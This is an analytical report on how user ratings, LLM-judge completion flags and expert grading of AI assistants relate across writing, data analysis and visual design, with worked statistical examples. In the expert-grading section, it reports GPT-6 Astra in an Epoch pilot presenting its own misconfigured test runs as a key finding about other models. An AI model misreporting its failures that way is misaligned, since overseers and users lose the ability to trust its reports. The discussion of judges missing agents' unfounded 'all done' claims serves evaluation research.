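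Asking the agent to check again may not help, as the two failed self-reviews in the employee-prediction experiment showed. An outside judge that reads only the final message will repeat the agent's mistake. A judge that also sees the agent's steps could notice a program that crashed or a file the agent never saved, provided nobody has trimmed the log. If an analyst shortens long messages to their beginning and end, as Hicke and Tomlinson did for chats, the judge may see the closing "all done" but not an error halfway through.

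For the 1,000 reports, the company could have a program check that every section exists and every total matches the source data, then have a person read a random sample of the reports that pass. The person should also read some that fail, because a strict program may reject good work for a trivial reason, such as an unexpected section title.

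## Why do the two signals agree across kinds of work but only weakly in single conversations?

The kinds of work that Bing Copilot users rated highly also tended to have high completion rates. In an earlier version of the paper by Tomlinson and colleagues, the correlation between positive feedback share and completion rate was 0.83 across user goals and 0.76 across AI actions, with common activities weighted more heavily. The current version gives only "above 0.75". In the earlier version, the correlation between a thumbs-up and a "complete" flag in single rated conversations was only 0.28.

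### What 0.28 means for one conversation

Suppose that 80 of 100 rated conversations have a "complete" flag and 70 have a thumbs-up. A correlation of about 0.28 then looks like this:

| Completion flag | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61 | 19 |
| Not complete | 9 | 11 |

Approval is 76% in the complete conversations and 45% in the others, but the completion flag hardly helps predict what an individual user clicked. Guessing thumbs-up for every complete conversation and thumbs-down for the rest would be right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for always guessing thumbs-up.

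The correlation also can't reach 1 here. With 80 complete conversations and only 70 thumbs-up, at least ten complete conversations must have a thumbs-down, which limits the correlation to 0.76. The limit falls to 0.35 if 95% of conversations are complete and approval stays the same. The two signals could therefore look less closely related in writing than in visual design simply because writing tasks rarely fail.

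### How averages come to agree

A user's rating of one conversation depends partly on their mood and strictness, and the completion flag depends partly on how the judge happened to read the transcript. Averaging many conversations cancels much of this noise. If an activity has a completion rate of 75%, single conversations have a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, because each one counts as either 0 or 100. The average of 1,000 conversations has a standard error of 1.4 points. A true gap of 10 points between two activities is therefore obvious in averages of that size, even though it is hard to see in single conversations.

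Averages can also agree across kinds of work when the two signals are unrelated within each kind. Suppose users rate 1,000 editing conversations and 1,000 visual design conversations. Editing has 90% completion and 80% approval, and design has 60% completion and 55% approval. Within each kind of work, users are equally likely to approve whether or not the conversation is flagged as complete.

| Flag and rating | Editing | Visual design | Both |
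|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, thumbs-up | 720 | 330 | 1,050 |
| Complete, thumbs-down | 180 | 270 | 450 |
| Not complete, thumbs-up | 80 | 220 | 300 |
| Not complete, thumbs-down | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In the combined data, approval is 70% for complete conversations and 60% for the others, a correlation of about 0.09. This correlation arises only because complete conversations are more likely to involve editing. The averages for the two activities fall exactly on a line, as any two points would. Ten equally common activities spaced evenly between these two would also fall exactly on a line, but the correlation across the combined conversations would be even lower, at about 0.04.

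In general, the covariance in the combined data (how far the two signals vary together) has two parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within activities + covariance of the activity averages

This formula gives a rough estimate of how much of Microsoft's 0.28 comes from differences between activities. Suppose overall completion and approval are the same as in the example, and both rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across activities. With a correlation of 0.83 between the averages, these differences would contribute only about 0.04 to the conversation-level correlation. To produce all of the 0.28, both rates would need a standard deviation of about 26 points. Approval can't vary that much across the common activities, because their approval rates are all between 50% and 100%. The calculation is approximate because one conversation can belong to several activities, but it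 suggests that users approve more often of completed conversations within the same kind of work.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relationship between group averages also holds for individuals. In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson gave a classic example from US census data. Immigrants were more likely than other residents to be illiterate, but states with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates because immigrants tended to settle where literacy was high.

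The activity correlation therefore supports using completion rates to rank kinds of work by approval, but not to judge whether the sales manager liked her chart. Even the ranking is approximate. If both rates are roughly normally distributed across activities, a correlation of 0.83 means that the two signals rank about 81% of activity pairs in the same order. For AI actions, with a correlation of 0.76, the figure is about 77%. Most disagreements would involve activities with similar scores, so comparing writing with visual design is more reliable than comparing two writing activities.

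### Does the agreement validate the flag?

Tomlinson and colleagues say the high correlation shows that the classifier can measure a real signal. The evidence supports this modest claim, because flags assigned at random would not have matched the ratings of whole activities. The agreement also can't come from chance features of particular conversations, because the ratings and the completion rates come from separate samples.

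But the correlation doesn't show that individual flags are accurate. In the earlier example, the flag marks 95% of successes and 60% of failures as complete, so the observed rate is 60% plus 0.35 times the true rate. Because this relationship is linear, the observed rates correlate with approval exactly as strongly as the true rates would, apart from sampling noise. A judge that passes most failures could therefore produce the same correlation of 0.83 as a perfect judge.

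Those errors weaken the correlation in single conversations. If the true completion rate is 80%, this flag correlates at only 0.43 with true completion. If its mistakes are unrelated to what users click, an observed correlation of 0.28 with thumbs would imply one of 0.65 between true completion and approval. But the mistakes may well be related to the ratings. A judge that reads "thanks, perfect" at the end of a conversation may mark a failed task complete, and the same user may click thumbs-up. That would raise the observed correlation, so 0.28 could also overstate the true one.

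The two signals may agree across kinds of work because both depend on how concrete the requests are, rather than on the quality of the work. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the completion flag partly measures concreteness. Suppose that, for every kind of work, GPT-4o-mini marks 95% of concrete requests and 50% of vague ones complete, while users approve of 80% and 50% of the answers. If 90% of writing requests are concrete, writing has 90.5% completion and 77% approval. If only half of data analysis requests are concrete, data analysis has 72.5% completion and 65% approval. Any other mix of requests falls on the same line, so the two measures correlate perfectly across kinds of work, even though the assistant handles equally concrete requests equally well in all of them. The ranking would still show where users were less satisfied, but the differences would come from how they asked.

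A small group of activities with low scores could also produce much of the correlation. Suppose the two measures are unrelated across 90% of activities, and each has a standard deviation of 5 points. The other 10% vary in the same way but average 30 points lower on both measures. The overall correlation would then be 0.76, the same as Microsoft's figure for AI actions.

Visual design could be such a group, and its two low scores might have different causes, since users see the image but the judge may not. The activities also aren't independent evidence, because each conversation matched about three user goals and six AI actions on average. Microsoft publishes its metrics for each activity, so outside researchers could recalculate the correlation without visual design.

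### The same pattern in usability tests

Usability researchers disagreed about how task success relates to satisfaction long before chatbots, and part of the disagreement concerned averages. Nielsen and Levy reviewed published results from 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of cases, users preferred the interface they performed better with. They compared whole interfaces, much as Microsoft compares whole activities.

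In *Measuring usability*, Frøkjær and colleagues (2000) had 87 people solve 20 information retrieval tasks about programming problems. They found a negligible correlation between the time people took and the quality of their solutions. That result doesn't involve satisfaction, but Hornbæk and Law (2007) report in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* that the same researchers found no correlation among effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction and recommended measuring all three.

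Hornbæk and Law then obtained the raw data from 73 studies and calculated correlations at the least aggregated level each study allowed. In the 39 studies that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction, the average correlation was 0.16 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.23). This is weak, but the correlation was positive in 86% of those studies. Error rates, for example, were about 13% for interfaces that users preferred and 18% for those they didn't.

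Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, found a much stronger link in data from 90 usability tests, most of them from companies. They calculated the correlation in several ways. The table covers the 39 datasets in which users rated their satisfaction after each task.

| Unit of comparison | Correlation between completion and satisfaction | 95% confidence interval |
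|---|---|---|
| One user's attempt at one task | 0.42 | 0.36 to 0.48 |
| Average for each user | 0.42 | 0.31 to 0.52 |
| Average for each task | 0.68 | 0.59 to 0.74 |

Averaging therefore doesn't always strengthen a correlation. A typical test in the whole collection had about ten users and ten tasks, so averaging by user and averaging by task combined similar numbers of observations. But completion and satisfaction agreed more closely than in single attempts only when they were averaged by task. A likely reason is that a hard task lowers both for everyone who tries it, while a user's average also reflects how generously that person rates. Work activities resemble tasks in this respect, which makes Microsoft's high correlation across activities less surprising.

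The correlation between completion and satisfaction also depended on when users gave their ratings. It fell to 0.24 when they answered a single questionnaire at the end of the test. Sauro and Lewis suggest that people then also consider the brand, customer support and their past use of the product. Bing Copilot's signals have a different mismatch. A thumb applies to one reply and the completion flag to the whole conversation, so the two can differ even when both are reasonable.

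Sauro and Lewis probably found stronger correlations than Hornbæk and Law because the tasks and measures they studied were different. Most of Sauro and Lewis's data came from closed tasks such as creating an expense report, and 98% of their datasets included a completion rate. Only about a fifth of Hornbæk and Law's studies included one, and their tasks ranged from clicking on targets to writing essays and privacy rules. A handbook chapter, *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), likewise contrasts weak correlations in published research with strong ones in industrial tests. Chatbot conversations are closer to the published studies in their variety, so the correlation of 0.42 for single attempts may be too high to expect in them.

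The two signals also agree less when people don't notice their own mistakes. In six of Hornbæk and Law's studies, the correlation between how well people thought they had done and how well they actually did averaged only 0.22, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Sauro and Lewis note that people may not know about errors in the final result of a task, as opposed to slips along the way, which weakens the link with satisfaction. The sales manager's error in the March figure is an example.

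### Ratings of the Alexa assistant

Users of the Alexa cooking and repair assistant rated whole conversations, but Ferreira and colleagues still found that these ratings correlated only weakly with behaviour. They compared more than 5,000 ratings with 39 features of the conversations, including what users asked for and how far they got. The strongest correlation was with progress through the task (0.26), compared with 0.24 for completing it. Ratings were slightly lower when users spent more turns in the greeting stage (−0.16) or wrote or spoke at greater length (−0.14). Each correlation covers only one feature, so a combination of features might predict ratings better.

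The relationship in single conversations can be weak despite the gap between the average scores, which were 4.17 for users who completed a task and 3.05 for those who never started one, because the scores clustered around 1 and 5. If every score were a 1 or a 5, those averages would mean that 79% of users who completed a task gave a 5, as did 51% of those who never started one. The correlation would then be only about 0.29, even if the two groups were equal in size.

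Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether people could infer a user's rating from the transcript. Three annotators read 100 conversations, 20 for each score from 1 to 5, and rated them from the user's perspective. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but only 0.24 with the users' own. When the researchers reduced the scores to positive or negative, kappa was 0.59 among the annotators and 0.22 between annotators and users.

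The annotators must have ranked the conversations differently from the users who took part in them. Ferreira and colleagues instead attribute the gap to stricter annotators, whose average score was 2.7, compared with 3.4 for users. But 3.4 matches the average for all rated conversations. This sample had 20 conversations at each score, so its users must have averaged 3.0, and the annotators were only slightly stricter. A uniformly stricter standard also wouldn't lower the correlation, which depends on how the conversations rank.

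These annotators were trying to estimate satisfaction, but they did no better than GPT-4o-mini's completion flag, which has a correlation of 0.28 with thumbs on Bing Copilot. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the products and rating scales differ. Still, the weak link in single conversations may be due less to the model that sets the flag than to how little anyone can tell about a user's satisfaction from a transcript.

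## Does the same score mean the same quality in writing, data analysis and visual design?

ChatGPT users, like Bing Copilot users, seem happier with the assistant's words than with its numbers and pictures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) compared good and bad interactions by topic. According to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, good interactions outnumbered bad ones by more than 7 to 1 for self-expression, but only 2.7 to 1 for technical help and 1.7 to 1 for multimedia. If every interaction were either good or bad, about 88%, 73% and 63% would be good.

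These topics only loosely match the three kinds of work. Self-expression isn't the same as writing for work. When Counts and colleagues matched their own categories to ChatGPT's, they put analysing Excel data under technical help and analysing an image under multimedia.

*Beyond Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern in interviews with M365 Copilot users. Nobody said anything negative about its help with writing, but four of the six comments on presentations were negative. Six comments are very few. More fundamentally, all these figures show that assistants are worse at analysis and design than at writing only if equally good work gets equal scores in all three.

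### Equal quality, equal scores

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, an article on an intelligence test for children, explains that a test should show differences between people only if they really differ in what it measures. Without invariance, people with the same underlying level answer differently depending on their group. *Assessing Statistical Anxiety Among Online and Traditional Students* points out that this makes comparing group averages invalid.

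For assistants, the groups are kinds of work. In a simple model, the score for each kind is

score = a + b × quality

Suppose experts would pass 70% of both an assistant's writing and its data analysis, and each score equals a + b × that pass rate. If b is 0.8 for both, and a is 25 points for writing and 10 for data analysis, the scores are 81% and 66%, a 15-point gap due entirely to the difference in a.

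Progress is still comparable in this example, because 10 points of extra quality add 8 points to either score. Statisticians call an equal b metric invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing AI with human tests, describes it as one of the weaker forms of invariance. Comparing levels of quality requires both a and b to be equal. For the completion flag, this means sensitivity and specificity must be the same in every kind of work.

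Psychologists usually test whether a measure works the same way across groups, called measurement invariance, by checking whether the answers to several questions relate to each other in the same way in each group. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a single answer, so ratings alone can't show whether a difference in scores reflects a difference in quality. *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables* warns that two groups can differ on a test because it measures different attributes in each. Ratings may have this problem too. A thumbs-up under a letter might reflect its tone, while one under a spreadsheet formula might mean only that the formula ran.

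### What users can see at once

Some faults are obvious, some take work to find, and some are faults only to a person with different taste.

| Kind of work | Obvious at once | Takes effort to check | Matter of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A clumsy sentence | An invented source, a caveat lost in editing | Formality, length |
| Data analysis | A total far from the expected figure, an error message | A blank cell read as zero, an unsuitable method | Which comparison to emphasise |
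| Visual design | A misspelt word, a missing object | Print quality, legibility for colour-blind readers | Colour, mood, amount of detail |

How hard a fault is to find also depends on what the user already knows. A user who asks for an edit of her own email can tell whether the new version still says what she meant, but she can't see what is missing from a summary of a report she hasn't read.

Suppose 30% of the work of each kind has a serious fault, and users click thumbs-up unless they notice one. If they notice 80% of the faults in visual design, 50% in writing and 20% in data analysis, the thumbs-up rates are 76%, 85% and 94%. Data analysis scores highest and visual design lowest, although the quality is the same.

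Data analysis scored near the bottom on Bing Copilot. Hidden errors can't explain that, because they push its score up. Obvious faults may explain part of the low score for visual design. The argument about hidden errors is weaker where data analysis fails openly, such as when the chatbot says it can't open a file.

### How designers rate AI-made images and screens

Even professional designers often disagree about visual work. For *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 of them compare 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two designers chose the same screen 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for login screens, media players and some other types.

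These numbers limit how many people one design can please. If a fraction m of designers prefers the more popular screen in a pair, two designers agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². An agreement rate of 62% gives an m of about 75%, and the average is lower if some pairs divide designers more than others. So even if an assistant always delivered the more popular screen, at least a quarter of designers would prefer the other one. For forms, the same calculation shows that at most 83% would prefer the more popular one. Preferring another screen is a milder reaction than clicking thumbs-down, but differences in taste could lower approval of a design even when nothing is wrong with it.

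Thirteen of the designers also explained their choices for 106 closely contested pairs. Some wanted calm screens with few options, while others wanted more information in one view. They also disagreed about light and dark colours, decorative pictures, and how strongly a screen should emphasise its main button. The designers differed widely in how readily they called one screen "much better", with one doing so in under 1% of answers and another in 94%.

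Designers agree more about qualities they can check. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers rank flyers, logos, social media posts and other designs from four recent image models. They used nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. Agreement was significantly better than chance on every criterion, but roughly twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony. Overall, the designers agreed about as much as people do about food and films, and less than people do about photo-style images.

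The designers also marked each image for content that departed from the request. They found no such fault in about 55% of images, a minor one in 35% and a major one in 10%. They agreed even less on these marks than on the rankings. For more than half of the images, they were split only between "none" and "minor", and individual designers reported major faults in 3% to 26% of images. Even when a small fault, such as a garbled word, is easy to see, people may disagree about whether to count it.

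Both studies used professionals rather than ordinary chatbot users, and neither asked about charts of real data, which can look good even when a number is wrong. Neither study had people judge prose under the same conditions, so they show that taste matters in design, but not that it matters more there than in writing.

### Did the completion judge receive the images?

The completion flag avoids differences in users' taste, but GPT-4o-mini, the model that assigned it, probably judged visual work from the surrounding text. The prompt Tomlinson and colleagues gave the model has a single slot, for the conversation between user and chatbot, and doesn't mention images. They also describe the material they stored and processed as conversation texts.

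Suppose a user asks for a bake sale poster, the chatbot produces one and the user leaves. The judge might read only the request and a line such as "Here is your poster". It could mark the task complete because the chatbot said it had made a poster, or incomplete because the text contains no poster. The first mistake would raise the design score and the second would lower it.

The low completion rates for visual design fit the second mistake. But the users who gave thumbs ratings could see the images, and they also rated design poorly. So missing images can't fully explain design's low ranking, though they may have exaggerated the gap in completion rates.

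A judge that received the images might not do much better. Zhu and colleagues tested six openly available models that can read images and three systems built to score pictures. Averaged across criteria, none reached 0.55 agreement with the majority of the designers. A small model trained directly on the designers' rankings reached 0.61, and the estimated ceiling for a single rater was 0.74.

### Easy and hard requests

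An assistant's scores can also differ between two kinds of work because people make harder requests in one of them. Suppose an assistant succeeds at 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones in both writing and data analysis. If 80% of writing requests are easy, its success rate in writing is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. If only 30% of data analysis requests are easy, its success rate there is 70.5%. The totals are 17.5 points apart even though the assistant is equally good at both.

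Hospital statisticians have the same problem when one hospital treats sicker patients than another, and they call the makeup of each group its case mix. The usual remedy is standardisation, which here means calculating separate success rates for easy and hard requests, then combining them with the same weights for every kind of work. The last column of the table weights easy and hard requests equally.

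| Kind of work | Success on easy requests | Success on hard requests | Share easy | Overall success | Standardised success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 95% | 60% | 80% | 88% | 77.5% |
| Data analysis, equally good | 95% | 60% | 30% | 70.5% | 77.5% |
| Data analysis, slightly worse | 90% | 55% | 30% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

Standardising removes the gap when the assistant is equally good at both. In the last row, it reduces the gap from 22.5 points to 5, which is how much worse the assistant really is.

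If an assistant is better at writing on hard requests and at data analysis on easy ones, which kind of work scores higher overall can depend on how easy and hard requests are weighted. Suppose it succeeds on 95% of easy writing requests and 60% of hard ones, compared with 97% and 50% for data analysis. With equal weights, writing leads by 77.5% to 73.5%. If easy requests get 90% of the weight, data analysis leads by 92.3% to 91.5%. Publishing the separate rates lets readers weight them to match their own work.

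Labelling difficulty is the hard part. The label has to come from the request alone, because a judge that also sees a failed answer may call the request hard because of the failure. Even if the errors are random, mislabelling one in five requests in the equally good case means that standardising with equal weights reduces the gap only from 17.5 points to 12.5, since many hard data analysis requests remain in the "easy" group. "Hard" also has to mean the same for a speech as for a forecast, so the difficulty label needs measurement invariance too.

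The mix of tasks also changes over time. Counts and colleagues found that text refinement grew from under 22% to 28.5% of M365 Copilot prompts between June and September 2025, while information requests fell from 38% to 33%. If users rate refinement 20 points higher than the work it displaced, this shift would add about 1.3 points to overall approval even if the assistant did not improve. Programming's share also fell, perhaps because developers moved to specialised tools. If they now use those tools for their hardest problems, the score for the remaining programming requests would rise.

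### Who asks, what is at stake and which tools they have

Users also differ between kinds of work. In software and IT jobs, programming made up 20% of M365 Copilot prompts and text refinement 17%. In marketing and advertising, programming made up 2% and text refinement 35%. Ratings of technical work may therefore come more often from specialists, who can recognise a shallow answer, while ratings of writing may come from people in every job. Specialists don't necessarily give lower ratings, since novices were the least satisfied group in Microsoft's 2024 data. An analyst who knows users' expertise can standardise for it as they would for difficulty.

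Errors matter more to users when the stakes are higher. A user might forgive a wrong digit in a party invitation but not in a loan calculation, where it could cost money. If people's data analysis requests are riskier than their writing or design requests, approval could be lower for data analysis at the same error rate.

A rating also depends on the tools and data that the product gives the model. A chatbot that can't open a spreadsheet has to work from the figures the user pastes in, and one that can only redraw a whole picture may spoil the layout while correcting a misspelt word. M365 Copilot can draw on a company's files, emails and meeting transcripts, which a public chatbot can't reach. Bing Copilot's poor scores for data analysis or design may therefore partly reflect the tools it had in 2024. Tomlinson and colleagues note that newer tools may succeed more or less often at visual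 design.

### Revisions in writing

Users can fix a nearly good email by changing two sentences, but they usually can't fix a nearly good image themselves, and a nearly good calculation may be useless. Writing might therefore get more approval than design or data analysis that is equally close to finished.

People also revise through the chat. *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild* (Mysore, Das and colleagues, 2025) covers about 250,000 writing sessions on Bing Copilot and 68,000 in WildChat. It includes only sessions in which the user wrote at least two messages, so the results don't describe people who took the first draft or gave up on it. GPT-4o sorted the follow-up messages into types.

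The common types of follow-up were restating the request, elaborating on it, asking a question about the text, asking for more output, and changing the style or content. Each appeared in 18% to 30% of sessions. Open praise, complaints and courtesies each appeared in only 1% to 5%. A judge that reads a writing session therefore has to infer from the revisions whether the user was happy.

Revisions are ambiguous because they depend on what people are writing. Users who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject line, tended to ask for more options. Those who wanted a video script often had the chatbot write it in stages. For professional and technical texts, people asked what such a document should contain or asked for feedback.

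Two kinds of work could have the same share of thumbs-up conversations even if one needed many more attempts, because someone who dislikes the first draft may like the fourth. Counting every extra turn against the assistant would lower its score as much for a request for ten more subject lines, which can be a normal part of brainstorming, as for a third request to correct the same chart, which means that the first two attempts failed.

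### One thumb, several activities

Microsoft's labels make the kinds of work look more alike than they are, because one rating counts in full towards every activity in a conversation. The average conversation includes about three user goals and six AI actions.

Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations that involve only writing, 1,000 that involve only data analysis and 1,000 that involve both, and the approval rates are 80%, 50% and 65% respectively. Counting the mixed conversations toward both activities, writing scores 72.5%, the average of 80% and 65%, and data analysis scores 57.5%. Including the mixed conversations therefore reduces the gap from 30 points to 15. In general, if two activities are equally common and share a fraction s of their conversations, the measured gap is (1 − s) times the gap between the conversations they don't share.

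Tomlinson and colleagues do split conversations when they measure how common each activity is, so one with four labels counts as a quarter of a conversation for each. Splitting ratings the same way would give 75% for writing and 55% for data analysis in this example, which restores only part of the gap. Using only conversations with a single label would restore all of it, but would leave out much of the real work, and those conversations may be simpler than most.

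The software that labelled Bing Copilot conversations considered all 332 activities for each one, while Counts and colleagues considered only the 20 most likely and found fewer matches. With fewer conversations counted under more than one activity, ratings could differ more between activities in the 2026 data even if users' opinions had not changed.

### Testing whether scores are comparable

One way to separate good work from lenient raters is Rasch measurement, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to ratings of hateful comments. It splits each rating into contributions from the thing rated, the question asked and the rater, and it requires the questions and raters to work in the same way throughout. A simple version for thumbs, with P as the probability of a thumbs-up, is

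log(P / (1 − P)) = quality − strictness

When work has a quality of 2, a rater with a strictness of 0.5 approves it 82% of the time, and a rater with a strictness of 1.5 approves it 62% of the time. To estimate quality and strictness separately, analysts need several people to rate the same work and each person to rate several pieces. Chat logs rarely provide this, because usually only the user who asked for a reply rates it.

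A company could plant faults of similar seriousness in some finished letters, analyses and posters, show all the work to the same people, and compare how often they approve of the faulty pieces of each kind. If they approved of 80% of the faulty analyses but only 40% of the faulty posters, the ordinary scores for those two kinds of work would not be comparable. Participants would probably look more carefully than busy users do, so the experiment might underestimate how many errors go unnoticed in daily use.

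The company would also have to decide when a fault in a letter is as serious as one in a poster. It could compare how long a professional would need to fix each one. But a wrong formula that takes seconds to fix may already have led to an expensive decision, so the company would need to consider the consequences of each fault too.

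## Do expert graders rank kinds of work the same way?

Experts who grade finished work agree with Bing Copilot's users that AI is weak at much visual design. Those users also ranked data analysis near the bottom, but the experts don't consistently do so, and the evidence that experts would rank writing at the top is mostly indirect. The evidence comes from four tests in which researchers chose the tasks, and none collected thumbs-up ratings from users with their own reasons for asking. We can therefore compare how experts and users rank kinds of work, but not how they judge the same conversation.

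### Who graded, and against what

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), professionals compared unlabeled work by an AI model and a fellow professional. The graded set has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations, and a typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, averaging over an hour per comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a win rate of 12.5%.

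*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, most of which clients had originally paid for. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours. Three graders, drawn from trained workers and subject experts, judged each project. The AI passed if a majority found its version at least as good as the freelancer's, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

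The largest test, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), had no human answers to compare with the AI ones. It collected 60,845 ratings of answers that 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, gave to 6,648 work tasks from O\*NET. The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it, with 7 or more meaning it was usable without edits. About 60% of answers scored at least 7.

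Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own work and applied the standards it sets for employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes its October 2026 test, which gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading rubric. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

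The table shows what each test found for the three kinds of work.

| Test | Writing | Data analysis | Visual design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 models | GPT-5 led on plain text | GPT-5 did well on calculations, Claude Opus 4.1 on spreadsheets | Claude Opus 4.1 led on slides and page layout |
| Remote Labor Index, 2025 agents | Main writing categories left out; some reports passed | Some web scraping and interactive charts passed | Some logos and adverts passed; animations and floor plans failed |
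| Survey of O\*NET tasks, 2023–2025 models | No separate score | 55.6% for computing and mathematics | 57.4% for arts, design and media, text answers only |
| Epoch AI's tasks, 2026 models | Weak at picking out the key findings | Among the better results | A cluttered graphic, but acceptable basic charts |

### Writing

Mazeika and colleagues left content writing, business writing and marketing copy out of the Remote Labor Index because AI could already do much of this work and they judged that many such projects would reveal little. Their judgement agrees with the high ratings for writing on Bing Copilot, though it is not a graded result. Leaving out writing also lowers the overall score. If a quarter of the projects had been writing, an agent that passed 60% of those and 2.5% of the rest would have scored about 17% overall.

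The survey of O\*NET tasks gives less support to writing's lead. Legal work had the lowest acceptance rate, at 49.8%, although lawyers spend much of their time drafting documents. Office and administrative support, which also involves a lot of writing, had a rate of 63.9%. These job families mix writing with other tasks, so neither figure measures writing alone.

The kind of writing also matters, because a model could be excellent at correcting a report and still write a poor one. On Bing Copilot, the well-rated activities included editing text that users supplied. Epoch's models had to decide what was worth saying, and on research tasks they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings.

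### Data analysis

Epoch's graders found models better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement or learning a style from examples. In the November test, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, though not as well as an employee. By contrast, data analysis and design ranked lowest in the 2024 ratings.

Better models and tools are a likely reason for the difference, since more than two years separate the Bing Copilot conversations from Epoch's tests. Epoch's staff also write more precise requests than most chatbot users, which makes an analysis much easier to get right. The two results don't show how much each factor contributed.

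Experts can also find errors that users would miss. In a pilot experiment at Epoch, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A busy user could easily have missed the mistake, as the sales manager missed the March error in her chart.

In the survey, computing and mathematics had an acceptance rate of 55.6%, as did business and finance. Both are below the 60% average, but their tasks were also long. Computing tasks would take a person 20 hours on average, compared with 3.2 hours for office support. Mertens and colleagues found that acceptance falls by about 6.6 percentage points when a task takes ten times as long. By that estimate, the difference in length alone would account for roughly 5 of the 8 points between computing and office support.

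### Visual design

Tasks labelled "visual design" vary widely in difficulty. In the Remote Labor Index, agents in 2025 passed several projects that needed a single image, such as a logo or a Facebook advert. They failed when many parts had to fit together. A house looked different from one 3D view to the next, and floor plans didn't match the client's sketches. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

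Epoch's results show the same division. Epoch dropped a basic chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when the same model was given many examples of Epoch's style and asked to design a graphic, it crammed in so much information that the graphic was hard to read. An Epoch designer made a simple chart from the same request.

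Some poor marks for design come from files that display badly. GPT-5 lost to professionals in GDPval mainly because of formatting, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then instructed it to turn each page into an image and inspect it. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. The model hadn't changed, so the earlier scores had understated what it could do.

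Fable 5.2's 41.3% is one figure for all projects in the Remote Labor Index, but it probably includes a lot of successful visual work. About half of the index's 23 categories involve visual design, and only three are mainly about handling data. If half the projects were visual and Fable 5.2 still passed only 2.5% of those, it would have had to pass 80% of the rest.

### Comparing the rankings by occupation

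The survey of O\*NET tasks also allows a rough numerical comparison with the completion flags from Bing Copilot. Five broad fields have counterparts in both, although the survey's groups are wider.

| Field | Flagged complete on Bing Copilot, 2024 | Usable without edits, according to experienced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 92% | 68.4% |
| Teaching | 90% | 61.0% |
| Computing | 86% | 55.6% |
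| Architecture | 77% | 55.1% |
| Art and design | 68% | 57.4% |

The first four fields are in the same order in both columns. Art and design moves from last place to third, probably because the survey's tasks didn't require making pictures. GPT-5 wrote the tasks so that a model could complete them in text, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. A designer could therefore have rated a written concept for a poster but not a finished poster.

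The similarity between the columns is weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of five fields would be at least this similar about 12% of the time. The bottom three acceptance rates are also too close to rank with confidence. Even if every rating were independent, the 1.8-point gap between art and computing would have a margin of error of about 2 points, and the true margin is wider because each person rated several answers.

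The two measures differ more clearly in their levels than in how they rank kinds of work. Experienced workers' acceptance rates were 11 to 30 percentage points lower than the completion rates based on the flag. The flag may be lenient, but the survey's tasks were also much longer than a typical chatbot request, and its raters required work that needed no editing.

### When graders disagree

Two professionals grading the same work in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0. Agreement between two graders is then

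agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

averaged over all pairs. A tie against a win counts as half agreement. If both graders chose the model 40% of the time, a tie 10% and the professional 50%, but did so at random, the formula would give 51%. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa turns 71% into about 0.41. That is better than the 0.25 between the two people who labelled chatbot conversations for completion, but far from a firm ground truth.

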